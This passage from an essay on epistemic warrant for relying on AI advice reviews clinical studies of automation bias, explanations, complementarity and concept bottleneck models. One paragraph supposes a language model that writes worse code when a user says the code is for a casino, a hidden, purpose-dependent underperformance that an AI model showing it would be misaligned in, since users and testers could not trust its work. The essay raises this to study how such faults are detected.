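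Few other fields have a check that is so easy and dependable. In the clinic where 1% of lesions are malignant, a pathologist could examine every flagged lesion, which would take 6.5 biopsies for each cancer found. Checking the cleared lesions too would take more than 900 biopsies for each further cancer, which is more than clinics can do. So when the system flags a lesion, a doctor can rely on it only to decide whom to biopsy, but when it clears one, the doctor has to rely on it for the diagnosis.

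### Advice without a right answer to check

A record is a count of correct answers, and for much of the advice people now seek from chatbots there are no correct answers to count. Nobody can look up, for example, whether a company should hire the more experienced candidate or the more creative one. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging such advice by how well it survives changes to the question. They use "warrant" to mean the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support. This property of the recommendation differs from a person's warrant for relying on it, though it may contribute to that warrant.

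Warrant in their sense cannot be observed directly, so they estimate it with what they call a reliance certificate. A program prompts a language model to choose between two options, then repeats the question and varies it. The certificate depends on the first kind of change that makes the model switch to the other option.

| Change to the question | Example | Result if the model switches |
|---|---|---|
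| None: the same question ten more times | "Is a laptop or a tablet better for college students?" | No Warrant |
| Different presentation of the same decision | The options in reverse order, or "worse" for "better" | No Warrant |
| A narrower question | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| A broader or related question | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

If the model never changes its recommendation, the recommendation receives Strong Warrant. A Conditional Warrant is often the most useful result, because it shows the user which detail to settle first. For example, a parent who learns that the advice changes for engineering students will know to ask what their child plans to study.

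Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on seven models and 100 everyday questions. GPT-5.6 Sol received No Warrant for 25 of the questions, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B received it for 81. The certificates differed from the models' own stated confidence. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat venue, yet they changed their answers when the program repeated or rephrased the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence when asked whether Spanish or Russian is the more useful language to learn, but it never changed its answer.

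No right answers were available, so the certificates had to be tested another way. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another significantly more on questions where the model's certificate was stronger. In a separate test, experts had sorted 40 questions into the four levels beforehand. GPT-5.6 Sol's certificates matched the experts' level for 60% of the questions and GPT-4.1 nano's for 30%, compared with 25% expected by chance. The experts had also named the better option for 30 of the questions, and whenever a model received a certificate above No Warrant on one of these, it had chosen the same option as the experts.

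That last result is encouraging because it connects stability with an independent judgment of quality. Agreement among ordinary people is weaker evidence. When participants had to say whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, they split about 14 to 8, though the answer is much clearer than that split suggests. A stable answer can also be wrong, and Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything it recommends. The test also uses few variations. A model that keeps its answer on all eight narrower versions of a question might still switch on as many as 31% of such versions, even if the eight were a random sample.

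So the certificate is a better source of defeaters than of warrant. A recommendation that changes when the options swap places gives the user almost no reason to follow it. One that passes every test meets a minimum standard, but the user still needs another reason to think the model judges such matters well. The method requires output match, since the variations make sense only if the model and the user are answering the same question. It doesn't require feature match, although it can uncover, from the outside, some of the humanly recognisable conditions an answer depends on.

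Any test that varies the question depends on someone thinking of the variations that matter. Suppose a language model writes good code when the user says it is for a shop's website, and worse code when the user says it is for a casino's. This is the scanner problem again, except that the cases differ in the user's stated reason for wanting the code. Few testers would think to record that reason, because it doesn't affect whether a given piece of code is correct.

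Anyone can understand the difference between a shop and a casino, so a lack of human concepts would not be the obstacle. A tester who suspected that the stated purpose affected the model's performance could check by giving it identical tasks with different stated purposes, without knowing anything about its internal features. But the tester still wouldn't know why the model did worse, and so would find it hard to predict which other purposes might have the same effect.

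## How clinicians in fact rely on AI advice

One argument for letting users see a system's features was that they might notice faults the testers had missed. To test whether clinicians do this, researchers have given them AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, with and without reasons, and recorded which advice they followed.

Experiments like these can test the error-detection argument's prediction that users who see a system's reasons will reject more of its wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones. They cannot show what warrant is. Even if explanations turned out to be useless for catching errors, someone could still hold that a doctor who grasps no reasons has no warrant. A reliabilist could count explanations among the things that make a doctor's judgments reliable if they turned out to be very useful.

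### What overriding costs

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) define in *Automation Bias in Mammography* as people's propensity to favour suggestions from automated decision-making systems. A doctor and a system achieve complementarity when they make fewer errors together than either makes alone.

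When the system is more accurate than the doctor, complementarity (the pair outperforming either alone) depends on which of the system's answers the doctor overrides. Suppose a system classifies 100 lesions as malignant or benign and gets 85 right. A dermatologist overrides it 15 times, correcting 5 errors and replacing 10 right labels with wrong ones, so the pair gets 85 + 5 − 10 = 80 right. With only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides correct errors.

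The dermatologist in this example has some skill at spotting errors. A third of the labels she rejected were wrong, compared with 15% of all the labels, so her rejections caught errors more than twice as often as random rejections would have. Her patients would still have received more correct diagnoses if she had accepted every label. The odds are worse when there are more than two possible answers, because a doctor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

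The count treats all errors as equally bad, so it understates the value of overriding "benign" to order a biopsy.

### Radiologists who followed too much

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each image, the radiologists saw a category suggested by what was presented to them as an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

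| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares two different sets of images, and nobody read either set without suggestions, so the radiologists may have done worse on the 12 images with wrong suggestions because those images were harder. The direction of the mistakes is better evidence of automation bias. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists moved further towards it than the others did, scoring 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced.

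The inexperienced radiologists also rejected good advice. The AI's suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 later images, or 70%. If the rates in the table held for those images, the inexperienced group rated about 62% of them correctly and would have done better by copying every suggestion. The very experienced group rated about 71% correctly, only slightly more than if they had copied every suggestion.

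A later experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes suggests how wrong AI advice leads them to miss cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers they detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. An explanation that marks suspicious areas would not have helped, because the AI had found nothing suspicious there.

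### Dermatologists who followed too little

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found the opposite problem. They recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through an email to members of a German professional association. Each dermatologist placed 24 photographed lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw a simulated AI's advice, given without reasons, and could revise the answer. The advice was right for 19 of the 24 lesions, and the dermatologists knew it was about 80% accurate.

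In 1,384 judgments, the dermatologist was wrong at first while the simulated AI was right, and only 10% of these ended with the right answer. In another 569, the dermatologist was right at first while the AI was wrong, and 86% of these stayed right. The dermatologists' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, while the AI alone was right 79% of the time.

The override calculation shows where the difference went. In 1,741 of the 5,352 final judgments, the dermatologist was right and the AI wrong, or the reverse. The AI was wrong in 490 of these, or 28%, when overriding would have paid only above 50%. Someone rejecting the AI's labels at random would have hit errors 21% of the time, so the dermatologists were only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to reject. (An answer near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so some of these dermatologists were undecided and had not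 rejected the advice outright.)

A real AI system's errors may be even harder to catch than those in Küper and colleagues' study. They chose at random which lesions the AI would get wrong, so some of its mistakes probably concerned lesions that any dermatologist would recognise. A real system is likely to fail more often on ambiguous lesions, where dermatologists need help too.

More trust would not have solved the problem, because dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely both to switch to its right answers and to give up their own right answers for its wrong ones. More experienced dermatologists relied on it less, but those with over five years' experience gained no more or less accuracy from it than their junior colleagues.

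The two experiments may have produced opposite results because they presented the advice differently. The radiologists began with 10 correct suggestions in a row, which may have taught them to expect more. The dermatologists had been warned of the error rate and committed to an answer before they saw any advice. If so, a clinician's tendency to follow AI depends partly on how the advice is presented.

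### Whether reasons help users catch errors

The most direct test of the error-detection argument is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which used models with known faults. The researchers gave clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, reports that 457 clinicians took part. Each judged two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Some also saw images explaining the predictions.

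Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over unaided judgment with the standard model and its explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with the biased models, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm, even though they exposed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased models responding to irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

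This is strong evidence against the claim that users will notice a bad reason once they can see it, since any doctor has the concept of bone density and knows that it is not a sign of pneumonia. A defender of the claim can reply that an image shows where a model responded but leaves the clinician to work out what it responded to. But a defender who says this accepts that access to a system's features is not enough and that the form of the explanation matters. Experiments that display named concepts test whether words work better than images.

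Other experiments with images found little benefit from explanations even without planted faults. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 literature review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a map of the pixels that influenced it. Only the first gain was statistically significant.

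*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies, half of which found that explanations increased trust. In research by Naiseh and colleagues on prescribing chemotherapy, explanations made physicians and pharmacists more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones. Interviews suggested that this was because some skipped explanations that were long or seemed redundant, and others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

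The kind of explanation an AI gives also affects how clinicians respond to its advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues on AI-assisted reading of X-rays. Some radiologists received local explanations, which pointed to features of the image they were reading. Others received global explanations, which used prototypes to show how the system worked in general. Those given local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice, and were largely unaware of the influence. The greater accuracy is a reason to explain the particular case. However, a doctor who becomes more receptive to a mostly accurate system will become more accurate even without judging its reasons. If the explanations worked mainly in this way, they did not give the radiologists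 the grasp of reasons that understanding-based views require.

Kraft and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in their own experiment with eight professionals who mark brief disturbances of sleep in overnight recordings. One version of their system showed only its outputs, while the other also showed which signals had influenced them, its confidence scores and its threshold. When the professionals used the second version to review work they had already done, their median performance at marking events was about 30% better than with the first. The review took extra time, and eight people are too few to support a general conclusion. The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of seeing the signals from that of seeing the confidence scores.

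Confidence scores can mislead users. When Dratsch's results appeared, a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release suggested showing the probability of each output to guard against automation bias. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested such scores on 28 people who work in breast cancer care, most of them radiologists. High scores led them to over-rely on the system and made their diagnoses less accurate, while low scores made them slower and more cautious. A score can help users decide which advice to doubt only if it is lower when the system is wrong.

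### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can give reasons in ordinary medical prose, which should suit the error-detection argument better than coloured pixels. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the other three had help from GPT-4. It gave one group a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief argument for each, and the third step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

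The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given only a diagnosis. Neither of the other two formats improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount over working without AI.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists adopted the model's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. When it came without reasoning, they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the model's brief remarks about the case were correct. These rates don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. They are also based on very few cases, since the model was wrong about only four patients when it reasoned step by step and five when it didn't.

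Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the patients correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without. The reasoning group still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model was correct. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The reasoning may have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses, or helped those who rejected a wrong diagnosis find the right one.

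The list of five diagnoses had a worse effect. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists still adopted it at least 63% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the model was wrong about different patients in each format, but it suggests we shouldn't assume that giving readers more reasons makes them more critical.

Even if the experiment had clearly succeeded, the understanding-based view would face a further problem. The model writes step-by-step text when asked for its reasons. A radiologist can judge whether that text makes medical sense, but the experiment did not test whether the model reached its diagnosis by those steps. Sensible text can therefore make the model's reasoning appear to match the radiologist's when it does not.

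*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports another trial, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on open-ended diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. It also cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. GPT-4 is far behind current models, but greater accuracy would not make the physicians' task easier, because they must be more selective about overriding a model that makes fewer errors.

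### What clinicians ask for and what they do

Clinicians say they want reasons. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians in intensive and emergency care at one American health system. All of them rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights, and 79% thought over-reliance could harm patients. In interviews, an emergency physician described the right attitude as "trust, but verify", and others said they wanted to compare the system's logic with their own.

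Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to 16 people who care for patients with HIV, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The prototype displayed the risk that a patient's treatment would fail to control the virus, and the factors behind that risk. The participants interpreted the predictions through clinical indicators they already used, as one would expect if feature match helps people make sense of an output. They also said a patient's social circumstances were central to their own assessments.

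That second remark is relevant to the argument that clinicians need feature match to combine an output with other facts. Most of the experiments described here do not test this argument. The dermatologists in Küper's study had only a photograph, so they had no other facts about the patient to combine with the advice. Even if explanations do little to help clinicians reject wrong outputs, they might still help them avoid counting the same fact twice.

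Verifying advice is harder than saying one would verify it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants rejected 16.5% of the right recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they reported trusting the wrong ones less.

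These participants were usually right to reject advice, since 77% of the recommendations they rejected were wrong, but this was mainly because the system was so poor. If they had been equally good at telling right advice from wrong in a yes-or-no task with a system that was right in 85 of 100 cases, they would have corrected about 7.5 errors and changed about 14 right answers to wrong ones. Together they would have been right in about 78.5 cases, fewer than the 85 the system would have got right alone.

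The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their professional licences. After each patient, they learned whether the recommendation had been right, which clinicians rarely find out so quickly, but they still accepted half of the wrong advice.

### Simulated and deployed systems

In nearly all of these experiments no patient was at risk, and the researchers controlled how often the AI was wrong. It was wrong 12 times in 40 for Dratsch's radiologists and 11 times in 21 for Choudhury's participants. A hospital probably wouldn't keep a system that failed so often. Frequent errors may put people on their guard, in which case clinicians would catch a smaller share of the AI's errors in ordinary work. But clinicians at work can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, and they have more reason to take care than someone completing an online survey.

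*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies, most of which measured short-term performance on a task. Few followed patients. About 86% reported some positive result, but the measures ranged from accuracy to whether users liked the system. Of 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits such as better accuracy or easier interpretation, and 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. Some studies reported both, because one format could help while another did harm.

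Trials in ordinary care have produced more encouraging results for AI assistance as a whole. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the radiologists' workload by 44%. The AI group had no more cancers diagnosed between screening rounds than the other group, so the extra detections were not offset by more missed cancers. In a colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

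These results are much better evidence about reliance in a clinic than any online experiment. They fit reliabilism well because they measure how a whole procedure performs on real patients. But both trials compared AI support with no AI support, and neither compared AI that gives reasons with AI that does not, so they leave open whether reasons would have improved the results further.

Long use of AI may also weaken clinicians' own skills. In a study Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI did cause it, relying on AI could also weaken doctors' ability to catch its errors, and testing a doctor and the AI together in their first month would not reveal this.

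### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

Researchers often treat complementarity as the goal of combining people with AI. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by comparing errors on a set of cases whose right answers are known. If *L* is the error of each party on those cases, the pair achieves complementarity when

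*L*(pair) < min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)}.

Küper's dermatologists fell well short of this. They were wrong 35% of the time with the AI's help and 36% without it, while the AI alone was wrong 21% of the time. Such failures are common. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people with AI often did better than people alone, but on average did not beat whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The pair did significantly worse than its better member on tasks that involve predicting a right answer, but did better on creative tasks, such as producing text or images.

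Ferrario and colleagues think complementarity is a poor standard for other reasons too. Researchers have no settled theory of how people and systems combine their judgments to achieve it. A hospital can establish it only after learning the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide what to do about today's patient. It leaves out fairness and other things that matter, and an average gain can hide worse results for one group of patients. It also treats a tiny gain that took the doctor an extra hour the same as a large one.

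They propose to treat complementarity as evidence instead. Extending Durán's computational reliabilism, they assess the doctor and the system working together in a fixed way as a single process. A patient is justified in accepting the resulting diagnosis if and only if that joint process is reliable. A record of complementarity is one indicator of reliability, alongside suitable training for users, tests on the relevant groups of patients and monitoring after each update. This agrees with Schmidt and Blatt's view that certifiers must assess the user as well as the system.

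On this account, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If a system never makes a mistake, no doctor working with it can do better than the system alone, but a doctor who always follows it is perfectly reliable. If a doctor is wrong in 45% of cases, a system is wrong in 40%, and the two together are wrong in 35%, they achieve complementarity, but their patients would still have little reason to believe them.

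Complementarity may add little once a hospital knows the pair's error rate. If the pair is right about 95 lesions in 100, a patient seems to have the same reason to believe the diagnosis whether or not the doctor or the system would have done worse alone. Ferrario and colleagues answer that complementarity is evidence of a division of labour in which each party makes up for some of the other's errors. That could matter if the system later developed a fault, because a doctor who has been correcting its errors might also correct the new ones. But the doctor may miss an unfamiliar error, so the hospital would need to test the pair on planted faults. When Jabbour and colleagues ran a test of that kind, the clinicians did not make up for the faults, even when shown explanations.

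## Experiments that show users the system's concepts

The images in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment showed where a biased model had responded, but not which features it had responded to. Concept bottleneck models give users the names of their features, so experiments with them come closest to testing whether feature match helps people judge an AI system's outputs.

### How a concept bottleneck works

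The model has two parts. An encoder, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, and estimates how likely it is that each concept on a fixed list is present. A predictor, *f*, then computes the verdict from those estimates alone:

*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

People teach the encoder its concepts by labelling examples, such as photographs of moles with irregular borders. The predictor is often a weighted sum. Suppose it adds two points for an irregular border, one for uneven pigment and one for dots, and returns "malignant" for a total of three or more. The encoder detects an irregular border and dots in a photograph, so the verdict is "malignant". If a dermatologist sees that there are no dots and switches that concept off, the total falls to two and the verdict changes to "benign". *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes correcting a detector in this way when it reports dots on unmarked skin.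 A user can also change a concept that seems correct to see how much the verdict depends on it.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, point out that the original evidence for these models didn't test whether users can notice which concepts are wrong. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced the models in 2020, showed that replacing wrong concepts with right ones made the verdicts more accurate, but a program made the replacements using the correct answers.

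### Emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with people from an online panel. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right, and received one of four kinds of help. Each of six concepts appeared as a box that lit up when the model detected it, and one group could switch the boxes on and off.

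| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three aided groups did significantly better than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from one another. With birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but the label-only group did not. This doesn't establish that the concepts caused the improvement, because neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group.

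The best evidence for the error-detection argument comes from the emails the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw only the label, and the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). The overall averages imply that when the model was right, both groups classified about 87% of emails correctly. The concepts seem to have helped people reject wrong labels without making them reject correct ones more often.

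Other results make this less convincing. People with adjustable concepts saw the same boxes, but they did not do significantly better than the label-only group on the emails the model got wrong. With birds, judging from the averages, people who saw fixed concepts were right about only half of the model's errors, slightly less often than people who saw only the label. They did better overall because they were right more often when the model was right (90% of the time, compared with 85%), but this difference wasn't significant either.

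The researchers also chose the items so that the model would be wrong on two in ten. It was right on 92.3% of the full set of test emails. If people who saw fixed concepts had rejected right and wrong labels in that set at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have classified about 85% of the emails correctly, which is worse than if they had accepted every label. They might have rejected fewer labels from a more accurate model, but the experiment didn't test this.

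About a third of the people who could adjust the concepts never did so (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). The bird group changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correctly detected ones, so those who made changes mostly made sensible ones. The group classified 88% of birds correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had changed none. With emails, changing a concept made no significant difference to accuracy.

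When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never adjusted a concept, the bird group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79%. But they removed less engaged people from only one side of the comparison, and the label-only group presumably had such people too. The researchers accept that this may explain part of the result, though they note that the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable gain with emails.

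The researchers suggest that concepts help more when people can easily tell whether they are present. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed 90% of the time for birds but only 74% for emails, where the concepts included an "operational tone". Their figures suggest a further reason, which is that correcting the concepts could improve verdicts much more for birds than for emails. With the correct concepts for every test email, the predictor was right about 93% of the time, hardly more often than with the detected ones. With the correct concepts for the birds, it classified all 59 test photographs correctly, compared with 81.4% for the whole model. Correcting concepts can improve verdicts only if the errors come from the encoder. If they come from the predictor, or from a concept list that leaves out something important, the user can agree with every concept on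 the screen and still receive a wrong verdict.

### Experts whose corrections changed little

Furby and colleagues tested a concept bottleneck model with 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor diagnosed ten photographs, each showing either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model displayed its verdict and its estimates for 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the doctors could change any estimate with a slider. The model classified 70% of these photographs correctly.

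Doctors adjusted no concepts in 88 of the 120 diagnoses, and in those they agreed with the model's verdict about 82% of the time. In the other 32, they agreed with its first verdict 66% of the time. The researchers conclude that doctors trusted the model too much when they made no adjustments, and that adjusting concepts brought their trust closer to the model's accuracy. But doctors had more reason to adjust concepts when a verdict looked wrong, so the model may have been right more than 70% of the time in the 88 diagnoses without adjustments. That would justify some of the extra agreement. The seven doctors who made adjustments were about as accurate as the five who made none (78.6% and 78.0%).

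Only 14 of the doctors' 93 adjustments changed the model's verdict. The adjustments generally made the list of concepts more accurate but did not make the verdicts more accurate. One explanation is that the predictor weighed the concepts differently from the doctors. If so, the doctors had feature match without reasoning match, meaning they could see which concepts the model had found in a photograph and still be unable to predict its verdict.

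The second experiment used Blackjack, with 104 people, mostly university staff and students. The concepts described the cards on the table, such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. People who saw these concepts chose the best move more often than people who saw only the model's advice: 91% versus 85% with an accurate model, and 81% versus 78% with a less accurate one. Across both models, the difference was only just significant. Letting people adjust the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further. Blackjack is a favourable case for showing concepts because a short list of facts about the cards determines the best move, whereas no list of clinical concepts is known to settle a diagnosis of melanoma.

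### Concepts that carry more than their names

Corrections can also fail because of leakage, which occurs when a model's estimate of a concept also carries information about something else. For example, suppose an encoder gives "irregular border" a value of 0.95 when a mole with an irregular border has surgical ink beside it, and 0.65 when it has no ink. If the screen shows any value above 0.5 as "present", the dermatologist sees "present" in both cases, which is correct. But the predictor receives the numbers and can use the difference between them to count ink as a sign of cancer.

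*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that describe a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. During training, the model's estimate of grade may come to include information about spread too. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread.

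Leakage is likely when developers train the encoder and predictor together. Training then reduces a combined error,

λ*L*_c + *L*_y,

where *L*_c measures errors about concepts, *L*_y measures errors about the verdict, and λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is small, the easiest way to reduce the total may be to let the concept estimates carry whatever helps the verdict.

To measure leakage for a concept, Parisini and colleagues compare the true concept, *c*, with the model's estimate of it, *ĉ*:

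leakage = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

Here *y* is the correct verdict and *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about it before anyone knows the concepts. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is above zero when the estimate gives more information about the correct verdict than the concept itself does.

Ordinary accuracy scores can fail to reveal this at all. The researchers trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, and both scored 100% on concepts and on verdicts. They then replaced each model's estimates with the true concepts. One model remained as accurate as a predictor trained on the true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than that predictor. In the second model, the features only appeared to match. Its estimates fell on the correct side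 of the threshold, but its predictor depended on other information in them.

Developers can prevent leakage by training the two parts separately and passing only a yes or no for each concept, but this discards any useful information that the listed concepts don't cover. If some cancers can be detected only from features no human can name, developers must either give up that information or risk letting it leak into the values for other concepts.

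A reliabilist could still rely on the verdicts of a leaky model that had done well in proper tests. Leakage is a risk for a doctor who uses the displayed concepts to decide when to doubt a verdict. The doctor cannot detect it by looking at the screen, so someone has to test the model by replacing its estimates. A large fall in accuracy reveals leakage, but the absence of a fall doesn't rule it out. A doctor's grounds for thinking that a system shares human concepts would therefore include other people's test results, the kind of evidence reliabilists already accept for the verdicts themselves.

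### Reasons in dermatologists' own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system whose reasoning dermatologists could check. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images with characteristics from an agreed list, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion. The system detected these characteristics and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two that indicate the disease. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for a similar network trained without the dermatologists' labels, so using named concepts did not reduce accuracy here.

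The researchers then asked 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, to diagnose a set of lesions first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its reasons. The reasons named the characteristics and marked where they were. The clinicians' balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 66.2% alone to 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the reasons raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant further increase. But the reasons did significantly increase the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, by about 12%, and their trust in the system's, by about 18%.

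Greater trust would be an improvement if clinicians placed it in correct diagnoses. When the system was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time without reasons and 67.9% of the time when given them. The increase was not significant, so the reasons may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped clinicians catch errors.

The experiment also measured how much the system and the clinicians agreed about which characteristics each lesion had. On its scale, two people who each name two characteristics and have one in common score 0.5. The average was 0.27 between the system and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians. The system agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, which Chanda and colleagues call strong alignment, but both figures are low. Dermatologists can share a list of concepts and still disagree about which apply to a particular mole,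 so an understanding-based view that required agreement on every case would rule out relying on most colleagues.

In a later experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose images when shown a system's diagnosis, and then to diagnose the same images when also shown its reasons. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a significant difference. The dermatologists always saw the reasons second, so practice may explain some of the gain. Greater willingness to follow the system may also explain some of it. In the 753 diagnoses for which the researchers compared eye movements, dermatologists agreed with the system 644 times without reasons and 658 times with them.

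The developers had abandoned the concept bottleneck used in an earlier version of this system because that version did not perform well enough on new images. It could learn only from images that dermatologists had labelled with characteristics. The developers added a separate output that predicted the diagnosis directly. The characteristics on the screen came from another output of the same network, and the diagnosis did not have to depend on them. The result is evidence that reasons in familiar terms can help dermatologists, but not that the system needs to have used those reasons for them to help.

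None of these experiments tested all four kinds of help on professional users. Bogani and colleagues tested all four on members of the public, and calculated beforehand that they would need about 340 people in each experiment to detect a small effect. Furby and colleagues studied 12 doctors and had no group that worked alone or saw only the verdict. The melanoma experiments included more professionals but did not let them correct the concepts.

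The professionals also had little chance to notice when a system relied on something irrelevant, because the lists contained only clinical concepts. They could see that a system had wrongly detected dots, but not that it had relied on surgical ink. In a better test, researchers would add ink and other irrelevant features to the list, train some models to depend on them, and see whether dermatologists rejected the resulting errors. The researchers would also provide patients' histories, to find out whether named concepts help dermatologists avoid counting the same fact twice.

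## Lending: the reasons owed to a refused applicant

Dermatologists want a system's reasons so that they can decide what to believe. A refused loan applicant wants reasons for other purposes, such as finding a mistake in the bank's records or learning how to get the loan next year. A demand for shared concepts may therefore concern what the decision-maker knows or what it owes the person judged.

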